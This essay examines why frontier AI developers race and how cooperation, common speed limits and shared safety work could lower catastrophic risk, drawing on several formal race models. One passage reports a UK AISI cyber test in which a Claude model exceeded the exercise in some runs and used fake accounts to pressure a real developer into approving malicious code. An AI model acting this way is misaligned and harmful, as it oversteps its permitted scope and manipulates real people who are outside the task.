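# Cooperation among AI developers before a rapid capability transition

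## What is a rapid capability transition, and what could developers cooperate on before it?

A rapid capability transition is a period of months or a few years in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from helping with AI research to far exceeding human experts. Researchers disagree about whether one is now beginning. Frontier developers have the most influence over its course. These are companies or state projects that can build AI systems at or near the strongest level in existence, and in late 2026 they include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete for customers, staff and computing chips, but they could also cooperate. The main argument for cooperating before the transition is that there might be little time to do so once it begins.

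Much of that case concerns alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Alignment is hard to check, just as a client who hires an electrician can see that the lights come on but not whether the wiring behind the plaster is sound. Alignment work also takes time, and developers have little to spare when they are racing, which means developing as fast as possible because a rival might otherwise get there first.

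### How AI research could feed on itself

The usual explanation of why progress might become so fast is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do further research. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecasts that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading American developer will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems working on better AI systems.

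People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes in a research update that some writers apply the term to any feedback from models into model development, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that needs no people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the strictest sense, a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and states that the company has not reached that point. In the loosest sense, recursive self-improvement is already routine. A transition depends on whether the feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating.

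Economists' models often put that question into a single number, r. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a common way to estimate it:

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) ÷ (growth rate of inputs to AI research)

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. If AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed, better algorithms let the same chips run more and better AI researchers, which then improve the algorithms further. In the simplest model of this feedback, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. For example, each doubling of efficiency takes about 70% as long as the one before when r is 2, and twice as long when r is one half. In Davidson's illustrative curves, software progress with r above 1 rises steeply within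 five to eight months of full automation.

Nobody knows r well, partly because some algorithms help mainly in very large training runs. Davidson imagines a technique that makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient and runs with far more computing power 4 times as efficient. If a company discovers this technique and then buys the extra computing power, it will credit the whole factor of 4 to better algorithms. Its estimate of r will then be too high for a period when the number of chips is fixed. Davidson expects the error to be small, because companies probably compare models released only a few months apart, but he calls on them to publish the data that would settle the question.

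Chips may also limit research, since AI researchers need computing power to run experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far extra thinking can replace scarce computing power. They fitted two versions of an economic model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and the two versions gave different answers. Whitfill returned to the subject in the METR update, which also considers shortages of data and the possibility that AI becomes good at research without becoming much better at other things. The update concludes that an extended and rapid acceleration remains possible, because none of the evidence for a fizzle is overwhelming.

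In a rapid capability transition, a short lead would matter far more than it does in an ordinary industry. If a product's quality doubles every two years, a firm six months ahead sells something about 19% better, and its rivals can still compete. If quality doubles every month, the same lead makes the product 64 times better. The leader also has better AI systems to do its research, so its lead in months can grow as well. At the extreme, this could give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one party to impose its will on all others. Theft, departing staff and published methods would help rivals catch up, and it is hard to predict how much of the lead would remain.

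### The signs of 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the feedback has started. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic's own figures support this view. By May 2026, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that people still choose better than Claude which problems to work on. A calculation by Thomas Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, converts the eightfold rise in code to a productivity gain of somewhat more than twofold for individual researchers.

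Outsiders have trouble checking such claims. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Even with that evidence, METR and Anthropic researchers were quite unsure how to interpret it. Tests of public models can't easily replace this kind of access. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report from METR's own evaluations that the skills that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

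The most striking number concerns pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Perplexity expresses the same thing as, roughly, the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing among. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record on this measure, even though it shows competitors where OpenAI stands. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity for the 13 models in that record, all scored on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The logarithm fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that,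 about seven times as fast. In natural logarithms, that means perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the break and 14% a year after it.

Several people have offered more ordinary explanations than AI building AI. The pseudonymous gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the models of 2026 benefited all at once from two years of ordinary human research and the computing power that had accumulated in the meantime. This fits the observation in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, score nearly the same, which makes the line before the break unusually flat. The post also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, which the blog doubts but cannot rule out because the sample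 of code is small. The loss also omits reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

Another sceptic, nostalgebraist, looks instead at benchmark scores, pointing out in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company sped up once, which looks less like a self-reinforcing loop than like Anthropic adopting one innovation, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, a year after OpenAI did.

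OpenAI's pretraining sped up sharply, unless the small sample is misleading, but the cause is unknown. Progress should slow in 2027 if OpenAI was only catching up, but stay fast if strong feedback is the cause.

### Bostrom's case for collaboration

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the classic argument for cooperating before a rapid capability transition in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary, gives the argument as follows. If several projects are close to building very capable AI and the first to succeed will reap most of the benefit, each has a reason to trade safety for speed. Collaboration that removed this pressure would allow more investment in safety, and developers would share their ideas for achieving it. Collaboration would also avoid the damage that a fight over the race might do, slow progress so that there is more room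 for considered responses, and make the outcome more equal.

The value of slower progress depends on what people do with the extra time. Hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. At a hazard of 1% a month, the chance of a catastrophe within two years is about 21%. If developers take four years to make the same progress and the hazard falls to 0.5% a month, the total chance is still about 21%. Taking twice as long therefore reduces the total risk only if the monthly hazard falls by more than half.

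Bostrom thought equal outcomes were good on moral and prudential grounds, and easier to agree on than one might expect, because a second fortune adds less to a person's life than the first. He cautioned, though, that future wealth may buy things people don't tire of as quickly, such as more years of life. Cooperation before the transition also doesn't guarantee cooperation after it. Several powers could still be at odds after a friendly race, and even a bitter race could end with one winner making the world's decisions.

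As a modest first step, Bostrom proposed the common good principle, under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Agreeing to share is easier early on, when nobody knows who will benefit most and so nobody has much to lose. But at that stage few people think the matter important enough to bother. By 2026 that indifference has largely gone, but it is also clearer who might benefit most, since everyone can see which handful of companies is ahead. Some uncertainty remains because, on nostalgebraist's account, the lead passed from OpenAI to Anthropic within about a year, and it could pass again.

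Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, objected in a comment published with the summary that many of Bostrom's proposals depend on low "recalcitrance", Bostrom's word for how hard AI is to improve. A highly secretive international project makes little sense if building AI is slow, incremental work. Brundage also doubted that safety and capability must trade off, because customers may reward careful firms and some kinds of AI may not work unless they are safe. One reader replied that policy should concentrate on the cases where such helpful incentives are missing, which answers Brundage's second objection better than his first. Many of the proposals do depend on speed, but this matters mostly for the more demanding kinds of cooperation, since a warning about a dangerous flaw is useful whether the transition takes eight months or twenty years.

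### Forms of cooperation, from weakest to strongest

Developers could cooperate in at least six ways, listed below in order of how much freedom of action they would have to give up.

1. **Telling rivals about dangers.** A developer whose AI agents attack computers that nobody asked them to attack warns the others, much as airlines pass on reports of near misses. It costs some embarrassment.
2. **Sharing safety work.** Developers give one another tests, monitoring tools and alignment methods. Some of these also make a product better, and then sharing them costs a commercial edge.
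3. **Common standards.** Developers agree on how to test, secure and oversee their systems. Someone has to check, which is the job of an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and practices. Amodei compares the role to that of the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks.
4. **An agreed limit on speed.** The aim is pacing: holding the growth of capabilities to a rate that safety work can match, without stopping development. A driver in fog does the same by going only as fast as the visible stretch of road allows.
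5. **A joint project.** Developers pool staff and chips. Bostrom thought an international project might need to be almost completely isolated from the world, a level of security that is close to infeasible. A software developer in the reading group feared it would run late and over budget, and preferred one core team in one place with outside teams checking its work.
6. **An agreement on future shares.** In an early deal the parties settle who will get what resources or power while nobody knows who will come out ahead, like colleagues who buy a lottery ticket together and agree on the split before the draw.

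There are two views on where to begin. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, the record of a 2019 strategy meeting, Duettmann, Karp and colleagues repeat earlier advice to start with concrete, low-stakes issues, because these create precedents and mechanisms for later cooperation. They mention partnerships between individual laboratories, industry and academic consortia, and communities of experts. Bostrom's reasoning about ignorance suggests starting with high-stakes issues instead, because a deal is easiest to strike before anyone can guess the winner. If developers spend years building trust on small matters first, the uncertainty that makes such a deal possible may be gone.

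An early deal also faces a commitment problem, in which a deal that everyone would prefer fails because one side will later be able and tempted to break it. For example, a tenant would pay for a new kitchen if the rent were fixed for five years. Without a lease that fixes it, the landlord could raise the rent once the kitchen is installed, so the tenant doesn't pay for one. Similarly, a developer with a decisive strategic advantage could break an earlier deal, and no court could stop it.

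A limit on speed can fail even when nobody plans to cheat, because a developer that stops alone may be worse off. When everyone at a concert is standing, they would all be more comfortable seated and would see just as well, but the first person to sit sees only backs. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing only its own choice. The solution is a common rule, such as a request that everyone at the concert sit at once, or a limit that binds all frontier developers at the same time. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, describes their employers as being in this position, each under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

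## Why do developers race when all would gain from a slower pace?

A developer can want the whole industry to slow down and still speed up its own work. In September 2026, OpenAI called for a slower race (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Two weeks later, industry insiders said the race might be impossible to reconcile with safety (Mills, 2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*). The usual explanation is that a developer bears all the losses from its own delay but gets only part of the benefit. Several formal models make this precise, with different results for how strong the pressure to race is and what would relieve it.

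### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the oldest of these models. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losing teams took.

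The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 10, a team that skips every precaution gains 1 point in a contest where capabilities differ by up to 10 points, so skipping precautions rarely decides the winner. If µ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable and the one that takes the fewest precautions wins.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins if e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

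Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when research groups knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Without this knowledge, the teams are in identical positions, so in equilibrium they all choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. To find s, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

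- **The gain.** Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Its own win is worth s and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so taking the win from a rival is worth the difference, se. The gain is therefore ε × se/µ.
- **The cost.** The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. The cost is therefore ε/n.

Teams keep lowering their safety until the gain equals the cost, which happens when se/µ = 1/n. Rearranged, this gives

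s = µ/(en), or s = 1 if µ/(en) is greater than 1.

With µ = 1, five teams at full enmity (e = 1) choose a safety level of s = 1/5, so the risk of disaster is 80%. Two teams at full enmity choose s = 1/2, for a risk of 50%. If their enmity is halved to 0.5, the two teams choose s = 1 and the risk disappears.

The five teams gain nothing by dropping precautions, because they all drop the same ones. Each still wins one time in five, and the winner's AI works only one time in five, so the race is worth an average of 0.04 to each team. It would be worth 0.2 if all five kept full precautions, but any team that did so alone would lose the race.

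In this model, information about capabilities increases the risk. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, the formula gives s = 1 and no risk if neither team knows any capability. If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability c chooses s = c/2, so weaker teams take more risk. The more capable team still wins, and because its capability averages 4/3, its safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 33%. If both capabilities are public, the leader keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. A leader ahead by 0.3 chooses s = 0.3, because if it chose more, the runner-up would take enough risk to overtake it. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 42%.

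Ignorance reduces the risk because a team that doesn't know whether it is weak, strong or nearly level with its rival has no particular reason to gamble. But public knowledge isn't always worse than private knowledge. For two teams with µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the formulas give a risk of 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when both capabilities are public. The model covers only a single race, so it leaves out how openness might build trust over time. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement needs.

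### Gan's race with a calendar

Nobody can measure µ or e for real companies, so those percentages only illustrate a mechanism. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar race in months and probabilities. Three companies develop AI from the point where it can do all the coding in AI research to the point where it outdoes top human experts. Each company devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research, chooses how much to devote to capabilities research, and uses the rest to serve customers. When the companies race, capabilities research gets 50% and customers get 45%. Each company's stock of computing power doubles every six months.

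The hazard comes partly from each month a company spends at a given level of capability and partly from each step up to a new level. Safety knowledge reduces both. At the 5% share, each month of safety research lowers the hazard at any given level by about 8%, which halves it in roughly eight months. If companies develop more slowly, they know more about safety when they reach each level, but they also spend longer exposed to its dangers. Gan calls the net benefit of delay the value of a month. If that value is 8%, one more month of delay by everyone would multiply the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by about 1.08.

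A company will accept another month of delay only if its value clears a hurdle, and Gan builds up the hurdle from three parts.

The first part is impatience, since the companies discount later profits at a rate r of 0.25% a month. Under a common rule that sets the same pace for all three companies, this is the only loss from waiting, because somebody wins the commercial prize at any speed. The companies would therefore keep slowing down until another month of delay was worth only 0.25%.

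The second part is that a company that slows down alone reduces only the danger from its own systems, which is a third of the total. It loses the full month but gets only a third of the safety that a joint delay would bring, so its hurdle triples to 0.75%.

The third and largest part is the contest for the prize. Gan assumes that half of the industry's eventual value goes to one winner and that a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. A company one year ahead of two level rivals would win with probability 55% instead of 33%. In symbols, with N companies, a prize share π and a sensitivity to head starts κ, the full hurdle is

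Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25% a month.

That is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The 37 months in the table's second row come from applying Gan's equation for arrival dates to the research share.

| Arrangement | Research share of computing power | Length of transition | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest for the prize, but each company counts all the hazard from its own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
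| Unshared hazard, but no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The contest and each company's undercounting of the hazard multiply each other, so removing either one slows the race a great deal. A company that counts only a third of the hazard will accept three times as much of it for the same improvement in its odds of winning. It is hard to say how much of the added risk each force causes, because the answer depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is done first and 39% if it is done second, an average of 65%.

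The common rule in this model also maximises the companies' joint profits when harm to anyone else is ignored. On Gan's figures, their expected value under the rule is about 3.3 times what it is under racing, even after discounting for the later arrival. But each company would still gain by breaking the rule. At a research share of 0.06%, a month of delay is worth 0.25%, far below the 8.25% that a company needs when it decides alone.

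### How slow is 69 months?

A research share of 0.06% is so small that it is worth seeing where it comes from. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of the computing power that goes into research. The stock doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every twelve. To cover in T months the ground that racing companies cover in 18, a company needs

research share = 50% × [(2^(18/12) − 1) ÷ (2^(T/12) − 1)]².

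For T = 69, the fraction in brackets is 1.83/52.8, or about 0.035. Its square is 0.0012, and half of that is 0.06%, about 1/830 of the racing share.

Under this rule, companies would almost stop capability research and use nearly 95% of their computing power to serve customers. A company would need 58 months of growth to have as much computing power for research as a racing company has on its first day. More than two thirds of the rise in capability would come in the last eleven months, so even the slow path would end in a fast transition. This path also requires each company's stock of computing power to grow about 2,900-fold in less than six years.

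It is hard to imagine companies or governments keeping to such a rule. The version with at most a year of delay is closer to what they might accept, and it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. That is a large benefit for such a short delay, but most of the danger remains.

### One careful company, or none with a secret

If one company alone slows to the 0.06% share, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57%, a drop about 27% as large as a common rule would bring. Rivals slow down when the prize is large compared with the rest of a company's value, because the other company's restraint has improved their odds and given them more to lose. When the prize is small, they may speed up instead. Gan's baseline is exactly on the border between these cases, so rivals don't respond to a little restraint by one company.

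More safety research also reduces the risk less without a speed limit. If every company raises its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing companies put the remaining 75% into capability research, and the risk falls to 54%. With the same safety share, a common speed limit would bring it to 4.1%. This is why Gan expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which audits safety but sets no limit on speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

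The most surprising result in Gan's model is that companies choose the 0.06% pace without being forced to if they all publish their capability findings immediately. They then work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead and there is no contest. Each company's research also moves the whole industry's hazard and arrival date in the same proportion, so the company makes the same trade-off between them as it would under a common rule.

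Armstrong and colleagues found that danger increases when developers know who is ahead, whereas Gan is concerned with sharing the discoveries that put a company ahead. Real publication would fall well short of Gan's ideal, because a delay of a few months gives the publisher a head start and research that a company keeps private restores the reward for speed. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. To get this effect, a government would have to make companies disclose their most valuable secrets as soon as they discovered them, which looks no easier than enforcing a limit on the pace of development.

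### Which of Gan's numbers are findings?

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to the model. Gan takes the 75% from *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, along with the judgement that a strict safety regime would lower the risk to 40%. Gan applies the 40% to a 12-month halt in capability progress while safety research continues, and this determines how much each month of safety research helps. Gan also assumes three companies, a prize of half the industry's value and a racing share of 50%, then sets the reward for a head start at whatever level makes companies choose that share. The model therefore can't show that the contest is strong, only that it would have to be to explain companies racing that hard at such a high risk.

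The level of risk matters most. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule still lowers that chance to 3.8%, but the companies' joint expected value rises by only about a fifth instead of more than tripling. The contest then explains less than half of the gap on average. When the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, no reward for a head start, however small, leads companies to choose the 50% share, because impatience and unshared hazard are enough to push them past it. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10%. At a full-speed risk of 5%, a month of delay at the racing share is worth 0.31%, barely above the 0.25% at which companies would stop slowing down even under a common rule. A developer whose leaders believe the surveys has little reason to want a much slower pace, and even less to give something up for it.

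The fit also fails for very fast transitions. If racing companies would finish in less than about 13 months, no size of reward for a head start makes a 50% research share stable. Each month of exposure is then so dangerous that slowing down partway helps little. In a 9-month transition, a company whose rivals choose 50% would do better by nearly stopping or by racing at full speed. If Gan keeps the original reward for a head start, companies race at the maximum share of 95% in both the 9-month and 12-month cases, with risks of 77% and 79% respectively. Davidson's illustrative curves, at five to eight months, would fall in this range.

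The discount rate matters less than it may seem. At 9% a year instead of 3%, a common rule would stop where another month is worth 0.75%, which by the table above still means 55 months and a 12% risk. A more serious simplification is that each company picks one research share and keeps it throughout. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, so each can respond to the other.

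### More developers, more risk

Every model here gives some reason to fear a crowded race. In Gan's baseline, two racing companies put 11% of their computing power into capability research and run a 53% risk. Three companies put in 50%, and four reach the 95% maximum, with a risk of 81%. Part of this increase occurs because the baseline holds the industry's total hazard fixed at a given research share, so each company contributes less of it as more join. When Gan instead gives each company's systems their own fixed hazard, a fourth or fifth company can make the others race less hard, though total risk still rises as the number of companies goes from one to five.

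Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result in a different way in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work, divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same industry total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the chance of doom when it arrives is higher.

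They also identify a critical number of firms above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firms, which race anyway. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose five equal firms are racing, with a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which each firm loses 10, and that otherwise one of them wins a prize worth 6. A firm that stays in expects −5 + 0.6 = −4.4, while a firm that drops out expects −5 if the risk stays the same. All five would prefer that nobody raced, since each would then get 0.

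This could explain why the heads of AI companies warn of disaster and ask for regulation while they keep building. A firm in this position would sincerely prefer a rule that also bound its rivals, though critics often see the combination as insincere.

Extra resources always bring arrival forward, but their effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. They make the outcome safer when few firms are racing, since each can do more safety work as well as move faster, and more dangerous when many are. A tax on chips could therefore make the outcome more dangerous in an industry of two or three developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are also more hopeful than Gan about a company that moves first. In their model, a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too. This can also happen in Gan's model, but only if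 the prize is large, and most of the risk remains.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. In their model, however, extra teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because the most capable of many teams is rarely weak enough to have a reason to gamble on safety. This exception applies only where the risk is already low. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, their formula gives a 3% risk for two teams and 1.3% for five.

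### What strengthens or weakens the pressure

All these models assume that arriving first is valuable. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) warn in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that this may be false. A company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and face clearer regulation. Some business researchers think these advantages often outweigh those of being first. AI development may also be a continuing contest to stay ahead, with no finish line. Close competitors would still feel pressure to cut corners, but losing one round would harm them less than losing a race with a single winner.

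Companies in other industries can also gain a great deal from reaching the market early, but they don't usually neglect safety to do so. Drug companies, for example, don't usually skip their trials. The most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for the firms that sell them. These pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who aren't customers, and no court can make a company pay for a catastrophe that does more damage than the company is worth. If progress is very rapid, courts and regulators may also be too slow to respond.

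To find what helps cooperation, Askell and colleagues describe two companies that can each cooperate, by developing responsibly, or defect. Let p be one company's estimate of the chance that the other will cooperate. It does better to cooperate if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d,

where a is the value of mutual cooperation, b of cooperating alone, c of defecting alone and d of mutual defection. Five things therefore help: more trust (a higher p), a larger shared benefit (a), a smaller loss from being the only one to cooperate (b), a smaller reward for exploiting the other (c) and a worse outcome when both defect (d).

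Trust, fines and insurance do not all help equally. Suppose each company gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, and that if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting then pays more whatever the other company does, so even complete trust is useless until something else removes the reward for exploiting it. If a fine reduces the payoff for defecting alone from 5 to 3, cooperation pays once the probability that the other company will cooperate exceeds two thirds. If insurance against being exploited also raises the payoff for cooperating alone from 0 to 1, that probability only has to exceed one half.

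The first set of numbers is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard game theory example of a situation where each side gains by defecting, whatever the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, disputes that this describes AI and invites readers to enter their own estimates of the probability of doom. The estimate matters because if a company thinks that defecting would probably kill everyone, including its own staff, then c may be lower than a, in which case the main obstacle is fear of what the other side will do.

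OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the same work, gives examples from other industries. Makers of USB connectors gain nothing by departing from the standard, because their products would no longer fit other devices. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear companies funded their own private inspectorate, since another accident anywhere would have hurt them all. AI developers share a danger as nuclear companies do, but one that skips a safety test is not automatically penalized as a connector maker would be, because its product still works with everything else.

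Cooperation is harder in a close race because a small advantage can change who leads. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race where teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes fewer safety precautions as its lead shrinks. By this reasoning, OpenAI losing the lead to Anthropic gave both companies more reason to hurry.

### Does safety really cost speed?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) explicitly states the assumption behind most of this work, that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely. If this is wrong, developers face much less pressure to neglect safety.

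The most direct evidence concerns the alignment tax, the loss of general ability that safety training causes. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards, so a model that falls from 80 to 78 has a tax of 2 points. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation research, finds that studies of such trade-offs measure different things and do not justify assuming that a loss is unavoidable. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic documents to a model's pretraining data made it better aligned with only a marginal effect on its general capabilities.

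Some safety work also makes a product better, such as stopping a coding agent from deleting the wrong files. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on quality, so fierce competition should lead companies to spend plenty on preventing many kinds of accident. But it also argues that companies neglect research on catastrophes that have not happened yet, which no customer is paying them to prevent. Similarly, in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, as quoted in Glenn K. Lockwood's notes, Amodei grants that learning to steer models has some commercial benefit but expects the race to make it increasingly hard to concentrate on the danger of AI acting on its own.

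Others reject the trade-off between safety and speed. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments can reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation, mainly by building up their ability to regulate in case they need it. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, presents a model in which developers who share their work progress faster and more safely, so cooperation can sustain itself. However, Young only sketches the proof, and the result assumes that sharing speeds up the developer who shares and that the pooled knowledge is worth more than a private lead. It is disputed whether these assumptions hold when a lead could decide everything.

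A weaker assumption is enough for the race models. Askell and colleagues point out that safety work may add to a developer's speed, as long as spending the same money elsewhere would add more. A company with a fixed number of chips always has to choose between using them for safety work and using them for something else. A three-week test also delays a release by three weeks even if it leaves the model no less capable, and the alignment tax does not include this delay.

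Gan's model depends least on the alignment tax. Its safety research takes only 5% of computing power, and slower development is safer because understanding takes time to accumulate. Safety methods that needed less computing power would not solve that problem. More productive methods would help, but in the model racing companies respond by going faster, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. The model's weak point is its assumption that safety knowledge grows with time, however much computing power a company has. If AI systems could do most alignment research themselves, developers with a hundred times as many of them might learn far more in a month than they do now. Waiting before such systems existed would then be worth less than Gan's figures imply.

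## How could cooperation raise the chance that alignment is solved in time?

Gan estimates that a month of safety research lowers the hazard by about 8%, but the model leaves out what researchers would do in that month. Cooperating developers could help them by giving them more time with each generation of models, sharing what they learn about failures and remedies, testing one another's models, and moving computing power and staff from capabilities to safety.

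### More time with each generation of models

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when people were already proposing one, because models then could not act coherently as agents or do much deceiving, cheating or hacking. Slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can act coherently as agents, and they can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can watch them go wrong and try out remedies.

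A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, provides an example of model behaviour that researchers can now study. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

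Some alignment work may be impossible until the system exists. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom imagines a control method that takes six months to design, install and test after the rest of the AI is finished. If the leading developer is two months ahead and does this work but its rival doesn't, the rival launches an uncontrolled system four months before the leader is ready. A developer with an eight-month lead could do the work safely on its own, but one with a lead of less than six months needs its rivals to wait too.

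The delays now under discussion are much shorter than a year or two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project uses a model to estimate the effect of applying this wait to every improvement from January 2027. It would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which would postpone the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if it were kept up throughout the transition.

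One objection to a longer delay is that developers accumulate computing power during it. If the stock of chips doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a developer that halts for two years will have 16 times as much computing power when it resumes. It could then skip the levels of capability that researchers had hoped to study. Pacing reduces this problem only if the speed limit still applies once the extra chips are available. However, alignment researchers can use those chips for their own experiments in the meantime.

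Existing models also remain dangerous while developers wait. Suppose they carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each month, and the transition itself carries a 20% chance if it happens now. Waiting two years adds about a 2.4% chance of catastrophe from existing models. If the delay lowers the risk of the transition to 15%, the total risk falls to about 17%, but if it lowers that risk only to 18%, the total stays at about 20%.

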